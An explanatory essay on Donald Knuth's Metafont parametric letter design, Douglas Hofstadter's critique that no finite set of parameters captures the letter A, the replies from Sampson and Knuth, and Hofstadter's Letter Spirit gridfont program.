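# Douglas Hofstadter's critique of Knuth's Metafont and the "spirit" of letterforms

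## What was Metafont, and what did Knuth claim for it?

Metafont is a computer language for describing the shapes of letters. Donald Knuth, a mathematician and computer scientist at Stanford University, developed it between 1977 and 1979, largely because he wanted to typeset his own books. He explained his thinking in "The Concept of a Meta-Font", the opening article in the winter 1982 issue of *Visible Language*, a journal about reading, writing and type. That October, the journal ran a long reply, "Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics", by Douglas Hofstadter, a computer scientist at Indiana University already well known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Hofstadter warned that Knuth's readers were likely to be too optimistic about how much of letter design a machine could take over by adjusting numbers. The two men disagreed about whether any list of numbers can define what makes a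 letter an A.

In printing, a typeface is a design for a whole alphabet, such as Baskerville or Helvetica. A font is one version of that design at one size and weight, such as 10-point Baskerville bold. A point is about 1/72 of an inch. Serifs are the small strokes that finish the ends of a letter's main strokes. Baskerville has serifs, while Helvetica is sans-serif, meaning it has none. Letters stand on an imaginary line called the baseline, and the x-height is the height of a lowercase x above it.

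Knuth defined a meta-font as a schematic description of how to draw a family of fonts. It gives rules with variable parameters, and each setting of the parameters yields a different font. His example was Caslon, which the American Type Founders specimen book of 1923 offered in sixteen varieties, from lightface condensed to bold extended. Counting the different sizes, Knuth put the total at about 270 fonts. All were recognizably Caslon, yet nobody had written down the idea that joined them. The designers drew a few critical examples and skilled workmen filled in the rest, much as Disney's animators drew the frames between an artist's key poses. Knuth wanted the rules written down so explicitly that a machine with no understanding of letter shapes could carry them out.

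### A pen instead of an outline

An earlier paper, Mergler and Vargo's *One Approach to Computer Assisted Letter Design*, published in the same journal under its previous name, had described a program in which a designer altered letterforms by typing in numbers. Knuth credited Mergler and Vargo with the first computer system for parametric letter design. He blamed its failure on the equipment of the 1960s and on its method of building letters from their edges with a limited class of curves.

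Metafont describes the path of the centre of a pen, and the computer works out the edges from that path and the shape of the nib. In a talk printed in Visible Language's *The Computer and the Hand in Type Design* (1985), Knuth gave the example of a heart-shaped curve drawn with a slightly broad pen. Its outline is complicated, but Metafont could draw it from eight points along its spine. The method also suits families of fonts. A designer can make a letter bolder by changing the pen and leaving the path almost as it was, or wider by changing the path and keeping the pen. Widening a letter this way does not thicken its strokes, whereas stretching the whole letter with a camera lens would.

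A Metafont program consists mostly of statements about how the parts of a letter relate. A designer can declare that the left edge of a stem lies one unit from the left side, and the computer finds where the centre of the pen must go.

Knuth paraphrased his program for the lowercase h in English. The letter is 10 units wide, with 18 units to the em (a printer's measure of width that varies with the font), before a correction for long or short serifs. Five key points fix its skeleton:

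- Point 1 lies about 2.5 units from the left edge, placed so that the top of the pen reaches the full height of the h.
- Point 2 is directly below it, with the bottom of the pen on the baseline.
- Point 3 lies about 2.5 units from the right edge, one third of the way up from the "e-height" (the height of the bar in a lowercase e) to the x-height.
- Point 4 is below point 3 and level with point 2.
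- Point 5 is the top of the arch. It sits midway across the letter, with the top of the pen slightly above the x-height.

The pen draws the tall left stem down through points 1 and 2, and the short right stem down through points 3 and 4. Subprograms shared with other letters add the serifs. To draw the shoulder, a thin pen then starts against the left stem and follows a quarter of an ellipse up to point 5. From there it follows a quarter of a superellipse down to point 3, widening from a hairline to the full thickness of a stem.

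A superellipse is an ellipse with squarer corners, popularized by the Danish designer Piet Hein. On an ordinary ellipse, the point midway round a quarter-arc lies at 1/√2, or about 0.707, of each half-axis. Knuth's program replaces the √2 in that fraction with the geometric mean of two numbers: 2 to the power 3/10, and a parameter that he called "the square root of 2". When the parameter equals √2, the mean is 2 to the power 4/10, and the midpoint moves out to about 0.758 of each half-axis, the same position as on Hein's curve. Lowering the parameter opens up the curves of the letters further.

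### Twenty-eight parameters and a psalm

Knuth called his own meta-font Computer Modern. He wanted to capture the "spirit" of the Monotype face used in the first printings of his books, and he modelled his design on it. The roman version of Computer Modern has 28 parameters that affect letter shapes, three more for spacing, and a few switches for choosing between alternative forms, such as two styles of g.

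One group of parameters sets vertical dimensions: the x-height, the e-height, the heights of capitals and numerals, and how far letters reach above the x-height or below the baseline. Another sets widths. Five parameters govern the pens: one each for hairlines, straight stems, curved stems, the round bulbs on letters such as a and f, and the proportions of the nib. Serifs have parameters for length, slope, crispness and "bracketing", the curve that joins them to the stem. One parameter sets slant, and another sets overshoot, the small amount by which round letters must pass the baseline and the x-height to look the same size as flat ones. A "fudge factor" thins the strokes of w and m, which would otherwise look too dark.

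Knuth demonstrated these one at a time by changing the type of his own article as the reader went along, and he deliberately pushed some of them until the letters broke down. Then he changed many at once. He set Psalm 23 in 593 characters, counting spaces and punctuation, and gave each character a font of its own, 1/592 of the way further toward a final group of settings. Character number *n* therefore takes, for each parameter, the value

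start + (*n* − 1)/592 × (end − start).

The x-height grows from 4 points to 6.4, by about 0.004 of a point per character, and reaches 5.2 at the middle character, number 297. The height of the h stays at 8.4 points.

| Parameter (in points unless stated) | First character | Middle character | Last character |
|---|---|---|---|
| x-height | 4 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| e-height | 2.3 | 2.75 | 3.2 |
| Hairline width | 0.26 | 0.63 | 1 |
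| Straight stem width | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Em width | 12.6 | 17.1 | 21.6 |
| Serif length (in ems) | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0 |
| "Square root of 2" (a plain number) | 1.414 | 1.357 | 1.3 |

Neighbouring letters look alike in style, yet the psalm begins in an old-fashioned book face and ends in a wide, modern sans-serif. The program for the letter h shows why the letters stay consistent as the style changes. Point 3, where the shoulder meets the right stem, depends on the e-height and the x-height, so it rises from about 2.9 points to about 4.3 without any new instruction.

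### What Knuth claimed for it

*The Concept of a Meta-Font* opens with its largest claim. Knuth wrote that precise instructions for drawing a letter can capture "the intelligence of that letter", and that one specification then gives an infinite variety of related letters. A single drawing reveals only a little of what the designer had in mind. A program also records how the letter should change when something else in the design changes.

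Knuth believed that people understand an idea better once they have taught it to someone else, and that a computer is the hardest pupil to teach because it has no common sense to fill the gaps. He concluded that nobody would fully understand the art of letter design until somebody could explain it to a computer. He expected this to be difficult because, he wrote, research in artificial intelligence had shown that computers can do most of what people call thinking but have great difficulty with what people and animals do *without* thinking.

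Knuth also had practical uses in mind. Manufacturers had begun making 7-point type by shrinking 10-point type to 70%, which he thought had badly lowered its quality. A meta-font could instead adjust the proportions for each size. It could also fit its curves to the dots of a digital printer, and researchers could use it to vary one feature at a time and measure the effect on readability.

Knuth was also plain about his reservations. He said a single design "cannot be expected to solve all conceivable problems", and he still found compatible pen widths by trial and error. A meta-font can produce infinitely many alphabets, most of which no one will ever see, so its designer gives up some control. The 28 parameters are specific to Computer Modern and are not built into Metafont, so another designer could use the language to write a meta-font with quite different ones.

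After showing what the parameters could do, Knuth wrote that playing with them might be fun, but asked whether anybody really needed a font "one fourth of the way between Baskerville and Helvetica". That sentence caused the most trouble. He was voicing a sceptic's objection, and he answered that people want variety. Any one setting might look silly, but the freedom to choose among settings met a real need, as five centuries of demand for new alphabets showed. Hofstadter took the phrase more seriously, as a hint that one set of parameters might span both typefaces. Nothing in the article demonstrates that. The psalm's type can change smoothly between two styles because both are settings of one program, which Knuth wrote with such changes in mind. Baskerville and Helvetica were designed without any such program, by different people two centuries apart.

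### Fifteen letters from the trade

The journal also invited comments from type designers and other specialists, and printed fifteen replies alongside Hofstadter's. In *A Profession Provoked*, Littlejohn (2026) finds few outright supporters or opponents among them. Most would accept the idea as long as people still made the judgments.

Charles Bigelow, a type designer, denied that the idea was new. He said printers had been building systematic type families for centuries, and that Knuth's one original step was "the explicit implementation of the design ideas in a computer system". He also cautioned that a computer needs logical descriptions, while the history of type is full of accident and idiosyncrasy. Hermann Zapf, the designer of Palatino and Optima, saw endless possibilities in the method and asked readers not to judge it by looks alone, though he wanted "brakes" on indiscriminate distortion.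 Zapf was hardly neutral, since Knuth's article thanks him for dozens of suggestions about Computer Modern. The article also thanks Bigelow and Hofstadter for help with the presentation. Promoters of Metafont quoted Zapf as ranking it with Gutenberg's movable type, and *Designing Type Is Still an Art, Computerization Notwithstanding*, from the Alexander S. Lawson Archive, expressed surprise at the comparison.

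Others disliked the typefaces. David Ford found them ugly and "amateurishly rendered", and thought that without convincing letters Metafont offered only potential. Alexander Nesbitt predicted "an infinite number of 'designs' but nothing beautiful". These are stronger criticisms of Knuth's drawing than of the language, since a better designer could have used it to write a better meta-font. Knuth was a newcomer to type design, and he had set much of the article in extreme styles to show what his parameters did.

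The Dutch designer Gerard Unger objected that "the gist of a type design cannot be found in its parameters". He argued that the heart of a design often lies in an intention that the designer could put into words but nobody could measure, so better drawing would not answer his objection. He still had some sympathy with the project, which he traced back to Fournier's type families in the eighteenth century, and he hoped that parameters would help research on legibility. Walter Tracy likewise wanted designers to use Metafont to carry out an intention they already had, and he made fun of the idea of fiddling with the settings until a new typeface appeared.

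### Knuth's second look

Knuth assessed Metafont himself at a seminar for type designers and engineers at Stanford in the summer of 1983. His talk, published in 1985 as "Lessons Learned from Metafont", is franker than the 1982 article. He said the main lesson was that the problem is quite difficult. He recalled opening the first large book set entirely in Computer Modern, a volume of his own published at the beginning of 1981, and finding that "everything looked wrong!" The sans-serif was a failure, the weights did not match, and the numerals 2 and 6 annoyed him so much that he could not concentrate on the mathematics.

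Knuth blamed his execution and stood by the three basic ideas of pens, parameters and programs. He conceded that he had been "extremely naïve" to believe that the edges of letters would come out right if the pen had the right shape. The pen gave a good first approximation, but the edges needed separate corrections, and he was about to rewrite Metafont from scratch mainly to allow for them. He also played down the endless supply of alphabets, which was "not usually an important goal by itself", and instead valued having to explain a design precisely.

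Knuth finished by considering how he might make a meta-font from the five letters, ATYPI, that the designer Sumner Stone had drawn as the seminar's emblem. He wrote a program for the A, with parameters for thick and thin strokes, for their taper and for the gaps beside the crossbar. It produced a fairly good likeness and a range of variants, though he doubted that Stone would approve of the variants, which he had extrapolated from a single drawing. He said he did not really understand the I and would want to ask Stone what he had meant before writing a program for it.

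## Why did Hofstadter think no set of parameters could capture the letter A?

Knuth had asked in passing whether anybody needed a font one fourth of the way between Baskerville and Helvetica. Hofstadter treated this as the key sentence of the article because he saw a much larger idea behind it. If a program could produce any such blend on demand, all A's would come from one abstraction that a computer could hold. He pictured this abstraction as a "software machine" with a finite number of knobs, his word for parameters, and every A that anyone could draw would be one setting of the knobs. He called this idea the "mathematization of categories". Knuth had also mentioned a meta-waltz and a meta-shoe, so a reader might easily extend the idea to chairs and people. Hofstadter wrote his essay to argue that mathematizing categories was very unlikely to work. He later reprinted it with a new postscript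 as chapter 13 of *Metamagical Themas* (1985).

The essay makes three claims that are easy to run together:

- The parameters of one typeface do not contain other typefaces.
- No fixed list of geometric features covers every A.
- No finite entity, whether a machine or a living creature, can produce every possible A and nothing else.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it, and the evidence gets thinner on the way down.

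### Baskerville does not contain Helvetica

Knuth's psalm seemed to pass from one typeface to a different one. Hofstadter pointed out that both ends came from pushing the parameters of a single design, modelled on Monotype Modern, far enough, and that nobody had chosen them in advance. He compared the resulting range of letterforms to a cloud of electrons around one nucleus. A program that joined Baskerville to Helvetica would need a cloud around two nuclei, as in a chemical bond.

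Joint parametrization, as Hofstadter called it, requires the programmer to find geometric features for each pair of corresponding letters, such as the a's in Baskerville and Helvetica. Both letters must share these features, and the features must describe both completely. Each feature needs one or more parameters. One setting of the parameters must produce the Baskerville a, another must produce the Helvetica a, and every setting in between must produce an acceptable a.

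Hofstadter thought that somebody with great patience might find parameters that cover both Baskerville and Helvetica. Baskerville has a round dot on the i and an elegant, sweeping tail on the Q, while Helvetica has a square dot and a stubby tail. Setting a parameter to zero can remove an unwanted feature. The dot could be drawn with the superellipses that Knuth used, since the curve |x|ⁿ + |y|ⁿ = 1 is a circle when n is 2 and approaches a square as n grows. But Hofstadter told readers to disregard the lowercase g, because the two g's differ as much as a B differs from an H. So even his mild example includes a letter that can't be changed smoothly from one typeface to the other. Knuth's own program used a switch to jump between its two styles of g.

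Hofstadter denied that the joint program would emerge from a program for Baskerville alone. If someone who had never seen Helvetica wrote a meta-font around Baskerville, and someone else then adjusted its parameters and got a perfect Helvetica, John Baskerville's design would have implicitly defined a typeface that nobody drew until two centuries later. Hofstadter compared this to a program for composing in the style of Handel that turned out to write like Ernest Bloch, a twentieth-century composer.

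This is the best supported of the three claims, and nothing in Knuth's article contradicts it. It is also the least ambitious, because although a list of parameters made for one typeface won't capture other typefaces, someone might still be able to make a better list.

### From two typefaces to all of them

Because the numbers and names in Knuth's sentence were only examples, Hofstadter rewrote it as a request for an X-point font that is Y percent of the way between any typeface T1 and any typeface T2. He then challenged readers even to imagine a 36-point font halfway between Magnificat, whose letters trail off into curling tentacles, and Stop, a heavy and very abstract face.

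People's inability to picture such a blend is weak evidence that none exists. Hofstadter had a better argument from computer animation. A television series about evolution showed the outline of one animal slowly turning into the outline of another. The animators had to specify which points on the two outlines corresponded, then adjust the pairing until the intermediate stages looked right. In 1982, Hofstadter could say that no recipe for this worked in general.

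To blend two typefaces, a program must describe both with the same parameters, so that each parameter can be set halfway between its two values. Hofstadter argued that if this holds for every pair of typefaces, then all typefaces must share one set of parameters, just as all people must have the same number of legs if every two people do. Knuth's sentence would then imply a "universal A-machine", a single Metafont program with a finite set of parameters, in which every combination of settings gives a valid A and every valid A comes from some combination.

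The conclusion does not follow from the pairs alone, because every pair can share some set of parameters without one set serving every pair. A number of legs belongs to each person separately, whereas a set of shared parameters belongs to a pair. Baskerville might share one set with Helvetica and a different set with Magnificat. Similarly, if Ann speaks French and German, Ben speaks German and Italian, and Carla speaks Italian and French, then any two of them can talk, but the three have no language in common.

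Knuth's sentence still implies the universal machine if it is read more strongly, as Hofstadter seems to have read it. He imagined a finished program in which a user could select any two typefaces as easily as a point size. A finished program already has all its parameters, so if it must accept any typeface, including ones nobody has drawn yet, those parameters have to cover them all. The argument then depends on whether a finite list of parameters could do that.

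### Shatter and the 56 A's

Hofstadter doubted that any set of parameters could capture the letter A mainly because of a typeface called Shatter, whose letters look like broken glass. On close inspection, it is a variation on Helvetica Medium Italic, but even someone carefully choosing parameters for Helvetica would not have thought to include one for breakage. A programmer who has seen Shatter can easily add a "Shatterizing" knob to the Helvetica program, or to the Baskerville program, but designers will keep inventing variations that the existing knobs don't cover. Hofstadter's other examples included Helvetica Rounded and Helvetican Flair.

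He compared this to winning a Nobel Prize. No winner thanks the committee for "my first Nobel Prize", because nobody thinks of the number of prizes as something that can vary until somebody wins a second. He also connected it to the frame problem in artificial intelligence, the difficulty of saying in advance which possibilities deserve attention. A person who promises to be at the station at seven might sensibly add "unless there is a traffic jam", but not "unless a volcano buries my car". No one can list all the conditions that might matter, and it is very hard to state rules that separate the sensible ones from the silly ones.

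The other half of Hofstadter's case was a page of 56 capital A's from the 1981 catalogue of Letraset, a lettering company. He asked what geometric feature they shared. A typical suggestion was that every A is open at the bottom and closed at the top. The A in the typeface Stop seems to break both conditions, many others break at least one, and for some it is hard to say what counts as the top. A Metafont program in effect answers a fixed set of questions about each letter, such as how wide the crossbar is, how long the serifs are, and at what angle the arms lean. Such questions have no answer when an A has no crossbar, or two or three, or when it has two separate strokes in place of one. Hofstadter compared them to a tourist from London asking where New York's Houses of Parliament are.

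In Visible Language (1983), Geoffrey Sampson, a linguist at the University of Lancaster, objected that some of the 56 were not A's. He was confident about a variant from the typeface Cathedral, and less so about Stop and Block Up. His test was whether a competent reader could read an inscription written entirely in letters that distorted, without first having to learn them the way one learns Greek letters. If Sampson is right about Stop, Hofstadter loses his most convenient counterexample, but he still has the A's with missing or doubled crossbars.

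The 56 A's are good evidence against any definition that requires one shared feature, but weaker evidence against finite lists in general. A programmer could write one recipe for A's with a single crossbar, another for A's with two, and so on, or in the worst case a separate recipe for each A. Those recipes would cover all 56 but might not cover a fifty-seventh. The claim that no list of geometric features will ever be enough therefore rests mainly on Shatter and its successors, where designers thought of things that nobody had provided for. These examples are strong evidence for the claim, but they don't prove it.

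### A limit on people too

Near the start of the essay, Hofstadter wrote that "no finite entity (inanimate mechanism or animate organism)" could ever produce all possible A's and nothing but A's. Even someone who lived forever and drew every A they could think of would miss "vast portions of the space of A's", because no recipe for them exists.

This limit applies to human designers such as Hermann Zapf as much as to Metafont, so it doesn't support the view that people have an ability computers must lack. Hofstadter explicitly rejected the idea that the "spirit" of a letter defies a computational approach. He thought that both machines and people could come closer and closer to covering the category "A" without ever covering it completely.

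### The comparison with Gödel

Hofstadter explained this pattern using the incompleteness theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems mechanically. For any reasonable system that can express enough arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. A system free of contradictions therefore cannot prove G, which makes G true. A mathematician can add G as a new axiom, but the enlarged system has an unprovable truth of its own.

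Hofstadter applied the logical terms "complete" and "consistent" to machines that generate letters. A machine for the letter A is complete if it can produce every A, and consistent if it produces nothing else. (Logicians usually call a system that proves nothing false "sound", and keep "consistent" for one without contradictions.) A machine can produce infinitely many A's and still be incomplete. For example, varying a single parameter continuously gives infinitely many A's, but they may all look much the same.

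He then proposed that categories such as A are *productive* sets. A set of numbers is productive if there is an algorithm that, given any program that prints only members of the set, computes a member that the program never prints.

A simple example is the set of programs that never print their own number. Suppose program x prints only members of this set. If it printed x, then x would be in the set, which means that program x does not print x, a contradiction. So program x never prints x, which puts x in the set but not in the program's output. Here f(x) is x. The true statements of arithmetic also form a productive set, with Gödel's G as the missing member.

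Hofstadter said his claim about categories was "not a mathematically provable fact but a metaphor", and he credited the logicians Emil Post and John Myhill with using it before him. The metaphor is a good description of designers going beyond every list. Taken literally, however, it would make that process mechanical, whereas Hofstadter relied on inventive people to go beyond the existing rules. For a set to be productive, the function f must be computable, so if A's formed a productive set, a computer could take any program that draws only A's and work out a new A that the program can't draw. Hofstadter offered no such function for letters.

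A productive set also needs definite membership, and it is doubtful that the A's have it. Hofstadter foresaw this objection and answered that mathematical truth has blurred edges too, since mathematicians disagree about the axiom of choice, which the other standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute. But Gödel's argument shows that a definite truth is unprovable in a definite system, and it does not depend on any blurred edges. If there is no settled set of A's, it is unclear what a machine would have to produce to be complete.

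Sampson agreed with Hofstadter that making a new chair or waltz is often a creative act that no listing procedure could anticipate. He thought Gödel was the wrong authority for this point, and preferred Ludwig Wittgenstein's analysis of the word "game". Wittgenstein had argued that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping resemblances. Sampson also noted that some categories are infinite and yet closed. There are infinitely many colours, but human vision and the properties of light fix their boundaries, and nobody will invent a new kind. The comparison with Gödel cannot settle whether the alphabet is closed, like colours, or open to invention, like chairs and waltzes.

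### Counting the A's

Hofstadter described an easy way to build a machine that generates every possible A. A program prints every pattern of black and white dots on a 1 × 1 grid, then on a 2 × 1 grid, and so on through grids of every size. Any given A will eventually appear, but so will every K, every picture of a frog and every other image. The machine therefore needs a screening program that keeps all the A's and rejects everything else. Hofstadter said only that this program was "very hard" to write.

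Hofstadter's boldest claim was that no recipe for the letter A exists, which is stronger than saying that one would be very hard to find. But a 32 × 32 grid has 1,024 dots, each black or white, so the number of possible patterns is finite, at 2¹⁰²⁴ or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. If it is settled which patterns are A's, a machine can read them out from a finite list, and that machine is both complete and consistent. A finite set is never productive, because some program prints all of it.

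A finer grid increases the number of patterns but doesn't change the conclusion. Allowing grids of every size makes the set infinite. But human eyes cannot make out unlimited detail, so if readers judge letters by how they look at some normal size, a finite list of distinguishable pictures is still enough. Nobody could compile such a list by inspection, since checking the 32 × 32 grid alone at a billion patterns a second would take more than 10²⁹¹ years. However, Hofstadter's claim was about what could exist in principle, and for a fixed category, taken literally, it is false.

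Hofstadter's argument works only if the category "A" can grow beyond what any one person would accept at any one time. If "A" meant whatever one particular reader would accept today, that reader, a finite organism, would be a perfect screening program for it. The alphabet plausibly does grow in this way. A designer draws something that earlier readers would not have recognized, people learn to read it, and it becomes an A. A list of A's that was complete in 1900 would not include it. This openness to new cases is the most convincing part of Hofstadter's argument, but it differs from incompleteness in Gödel's sense, because the truths that a formal system cannot prove are true from the start, while new A's join the category over time.

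The dots also help explain why Knuth's kind of parameter is appealing. Changing a parameter such as serif length nearly always produces a letter, but only one that the parameter's inventor allowed for. A list with one parameter for each dot can produce any letter, including Shatter's, but nearly all of its settings produce meaningless specks. Hofstadter was right that designers' parameters had not avoided this trade-off, though that doesn't settle whether numbers set by training can.

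### Was this fair to Knuth?

Hofstadter admitted that he was probably carrying Knuth's vision further than Knuth had intended, and he doubted that Knuth believed in the mathematization of categories. He described the sentence about Baskerville and Helvetica as a throwaway, but added that since Knuth had written it, "it's fair game". He said he worried about what readers might take from the article. The essay is reasonable as a warning to those readers but much less fair as a criticism of Knuth. The article had promised only related letters from one specification, yet Hofstadter headed one section "A Misleading Claim for Metafont".

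Knuth wrote a short reply to his commentators for the same 1982 issue. Littlejohn reports that he ended it by hoping that making the principles of design explicit might reveal "how little we really know about letterforms" and so help to improve the art. Knuth answered Hofstadter by name in a letter that Visible Language printed in autumn 1983. He wrote that he had never meant to imply that one meta-font could usefully cover all typefaces, or even all book faces, the kind used for continuous text. He doubted that it was wise to combine even the two main families of book faces, the Garaldes (old-style faces in the tradition of Garamond) and the Didones (high-contrast faces in the tradition of Didot and Bodoni).

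Knuth also rejected the condition that every setting must give a valid letter, so he had now rejected both conditions for the universal A-machine. He wrote that a meta-font should work over as large a range of settings as possible, but that nobody should expect acceptable results from all of them. He added, with some irony, that misunderstandings of meta-fonts might in the long run be more important than his own observations.

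Sampson thought Hofstadter was unreasonable to put so much weight on a peripheral remark, and he found the remark more defensible than Hofstadter did. He argued that Baskerville and Helvetica are both book faces, while all 56 A's came from display faces, which are designed for headlines and advertisements and often sacrifice legibility for effect. He thought researchers could reasonably look for a finite, though no doubt large, set of variables that would generate every roman book face, including ones they had not examined. Linguists attempt much the same when they write a grammar for all the sentences of English. If Hofstadter was right, each new typeface would require more variables and the project would fail, but Sampson saw no reason to assume this in advance.

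Hofstadter replied that most people regard Helvetica as a display face, so the line between book and display faces was far less clear than Sampson supposed. He wrote that the same designers make both, with their "wildness knob" turned up for display faces and down for book faces. In a restrained face, designers put their invention into the ends and joins of the strokes. Sampson had said that anyone who knows the P of a book face has a very good idea of its D, H and T. Hofstadter asked why, in that case, Zapf had needed seven years to design Optima.

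These are fair points about how subtle book faces are, but they do not show that the class is open-ended. A finite set of variables could still cover a category with a vague border, or a design that took seven years. Hofstadter's best reply was that designers in the 1930s knew thousands of typefaces, yet none of them foresaw Helvetica. But that shows only a failure of foresight, and Sampson's variables were supposed to cover faces that nobody had foreseen. Hofstadter seems to have recognized that argument alone would not decide the matter. He wrote that the only way to be convinced was to try to write a computer program that generates book faces.

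## What did Hofstadter propose instead, and how well did Letter Spirit carry it out?

When Hofstadter published his essay in 1982, he was already planning a program that would design letters, although not book faces. The project, named Letter Spirit in the author biography at the end of the essay, was meant to extend a few sample letters into an entire typeface. His students wrote the programs only in the 1990s, but the later sections of the essay contain the theory behind them.

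### Roles, quirks and rivals

Hofstadter thought the basic mistake was to build a separate machine for each letter. He believed letters overlap because they share components he called roles. A role is a function such as "crossbar", "post" (an upright stroke) or "bowl" (the round part of a b), and it belongs to no letter in particular.

A role has a set of tests instead of a list of dimensions to fill in. Together the tests give a candidate stroke a score, and the stroke need not pass all of them. A stroke that scores above a certain threshold fits the role well. Below that threshold it fits poorly but is still accepted, and below a second, lower threshold it is rejected. A crossbar that stops short of one side of the A can therefore still count as a crossbar, though a poor one.

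A designer who knows only that a stroke is a good crossbar knows little about how it looks. Hofstadter therefore added quirk-notes, which record how a stroke differs from what its role would lead one to expect. For example, a crossbar might slant or consist of two strokes. These notes can guide the design of other letters in the same style, but unlike a Metafont program, they do not contain enough information to draw the original letter.

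If the crossbar of an A slopes upward to the right, a designer can slope the crossbars of E and T in the same way. N has no crossbar, but its diagonal connects two uprights much as the crossbar connects the two sides of the A, and in some typefaces it is the natural counterpart. That diagonal already slopes, so the designer has to find an equivalent oddity, perhaps an unusually steep or shallow angle. Hofstadter insisted that no fixed table could match the roles of A to those of N in every typeface, because the right match depends on the particular letters and on what each part does in them.

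Metafont also keeps a typeface consistent by sharing measurements among letters. For example, one parameter can set the length of every serif. Hofstadter instead wanted letters to share a description that the designer would interpret afresh for each one.

Letters also limit one another. Some shapes could be either of two letters, and Hofstadter compared a reader looking at one to a ball dropped on a steep ridge, which soon rolls down one side or the other. If the upright of a T extends even slightly above the crossbar, the letter becomes a t. The letters h and k are also close, so anyone who varies the shape of an h has to know what would turn it into a k. A program with a description only of h could not detect when it had changed an h into a k.

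Hofstadter pictured a table in which each column holds one letter in many typefaces and each row holds one typeface. The vertical problem is to say what the items in a column have in common, and the horizontal problem is to do the same for a row. His one-word answers were "letter" and "spirit", respectively. He thought a program would have to solve both problems together.

### A program with its own taste

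Although the essay argues against parameters, Hofstadter wrote that a program to design typefaces "is not an impossibility". It would have to combine perception with generation and generalize from a few letters, possibly only one, to a whole alphabet. It would also have a "personal" taste that would probably differ from its programmers' taste and surprise them. That taste would emerge from the interaction of a great many features of the program, so, he wrote, "taste itself is not directly programmable".

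Eleven years later, Hofstadter and McGraw's *Letter Spirit* (1993) based the project on a bolder claim, that creativity is "an automatic outcome" of concepts that are flexible enough and sensitive enough to context. A concept is flexible in this sense if a nearby concept can replace it under pressure, as "short crossbar" might replace "no crossbar" when a letter is unreadable without one.

Hofstadter and McGraw explained what they meant by creativity through a program that they thought lacked it. Daffodil replaces each stroke of a letter with an ornament that a person has supplied. The result is a new typeface, but Daffodil has no means of checking whether an A still looks like an A. They required a creative program to make its own decisions, and they spelled this out in five conditions:

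- The program has rich knowledge of its concepts and of how they are connected.
- Those concepts and connections change with the context.
- It explores ideas as well as shapes.
- It can judge its own attempts, and then accept them, reject them or suggest improvements.
- It reaches a result gradually, by alternating between suggestion and judgment.

These five conditions describe a way of working, so a program could meet them all and still produce ugly alphabets.

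### Letters made from 56 line segments

The original goal was to design full typefaces as complex as Baskerville. Hofstadter and McGraw explained that this proved too hard, mostly because of curves, tapering strokes and other details that had little to do with concepts. Letter Spirit therefore works with gridfonts, whose letters consist of straight segments between neighbouring points on a grid three points across and seven down. Each of the 56 possible segments (14 horizontal, 18 vertical and 24 diagonal) is either on or off, so the grid allows 2⁵⁶ patterns, or about 72 quadrillion.

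Decisions on such a grid are coarse, so erasing one segment can turn an e into a z, and adding a different one can turn that z into an a. Yet by 1993 people had designed about 600 complete gridfonts and roughly 1,500 versions of the letter a. The gridfont Benzene repeats all or part of a hexagon in every letter. In Intersect, two convex curves cross to form each letter, with a few exceptions such as c and i.

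Letter Spirit's small grid makes the project manageable, but it allows only a finite number of patterns, so the project cannot show that the category "A" is inexhaustible. It can still test whether roles are a good basis for reading and designing letters.

### The plan: from f to t

Hofstadter and McGraw planned four modules. The Imaginer would generate ideas for a letter in terms of roles, without reference to the grid. The Drafter would turn these ideas into segments. The Examiner would identify which letter had been drawn, and the Adjudicator would check whether its style matched the rest of the alphabet. Each module would run many tiny routines called codelets, which the program would choose partly at random while favouring the more promising ones.

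In a worked example of Letter Spirit, the program starts with an f that has no crossbar and must design a matching t. The Imaginer first generates a t without a crossbar. The Drafter draws it, but the Examiner classifies the result as an l and finds nothing filling the crossbar role. The Imaginer then searches its stored concepts for one close to "suppress", finds "underdo", and interprets underdoing a crossbar as shortening it. The Drafter draws a t with a crossbar only one segment long.

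The authors called the step from "suppress" to "underdo" the key creative breakthrough. It illustrates well how a style can carry over to a letter where it cannot be applied literally. But it described what the program ought to do, and nobody had yet written the modules to do it.

### McGraw teaches the program to read

Gary McGraw built the Examiner first, because a program must be able to recognize letters to judge its own attempts to draw them. *Letter Spirit (part one)* (McGraw, 1995) describes the method in detail. The Examiner starts by joining segments into larger parts. Codelets attach labels such as "straight" or "left side" to these parts, and the labels activate the roles they fit. Combinations of roles then activate letters. For example, a post on the left and a bowl on the right suggest b. If no letter fits well, the program divides the shape differently and tries again.

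McGraw compared the Examiner with two other programs from the same research group. Netrec was a small neural network, and Dumrec compared each new letter with stored ones. He also asked people to identify hundreds of gridletters, from plain to eccentric, and ran a second experiment on how people divide letters into parts. The Examiner's pattern of right and wrong answers was close to the human readers'. The other two programs' mistakes suggested they were matching templates and simple features.

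John Rehling, who took over the project, reports in *Letter Spirit (part two)* (2001) that the neural network identified about as many letters correctly as people did but made some mistakes that no person in the experiments made.

The comparison is good evidence that roles capture something about how people read letters, but weak evidence against neural networks in general, since McGraw himself described both rival programs as rudimentary. Rehling also warned against dismissing whole classes of methods based on these tests. By 1999, a revised Examiner correctly identified 93.5% of a large test set, compared with 84.0% for people with no special knowledge of typefaces.

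### Drafting, judging and redrafting

When McGraw finished his thesis in 1995, the program could not yet create letters. In *Letter Spirit*, Rehling and Hofstadter (1997) still planned to include all four modules. Rehling's completed program has only three because he did not build the Imaginer.

A run normally starts with five letters from a human-designed gridfont, usually b, c, e, f and g. The Examiner identifies each letter, and the Adjudicator looks for three kinds of stylistic property: recurring shapes, rules that forbid something (such as diagonals), and departures from the norms of a role, which are the program's version of quirk-notes. The Adjudicator ranks these properties on six levels, roughly by how often they occur.

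The program then picks a missing letter for the Drafter to attempt. The Drafter can adapt a whole letter, for instance by reflecting a b to make a d, or borrow a single part. It can also draw one segment at a time, with codelets voting on where the line should go next. The Examiner and the Adjudicator score each attempt, and the program keeps the best version so far. A standard run allows 300 attempts, or about 14 for each of the 21 missing letters. In some versions of the program, a successful new letter can join the original five as a model for the rest, so the style develops during the run.

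The v in Standard Square, a plain gridfont made mostly of right angles, shows what happens when letter and style conflict. The Adjudicator detected the squareness in the five sample letters, but the Examiner accepts hardly any v without diagonals. According to Rehling, the program needed twenty attempts. As attempts failed, it gave less and less weight to style, until squareness hardly counted and the Drafter produced an ordinary v with diagonals, which the Examiner accepted.

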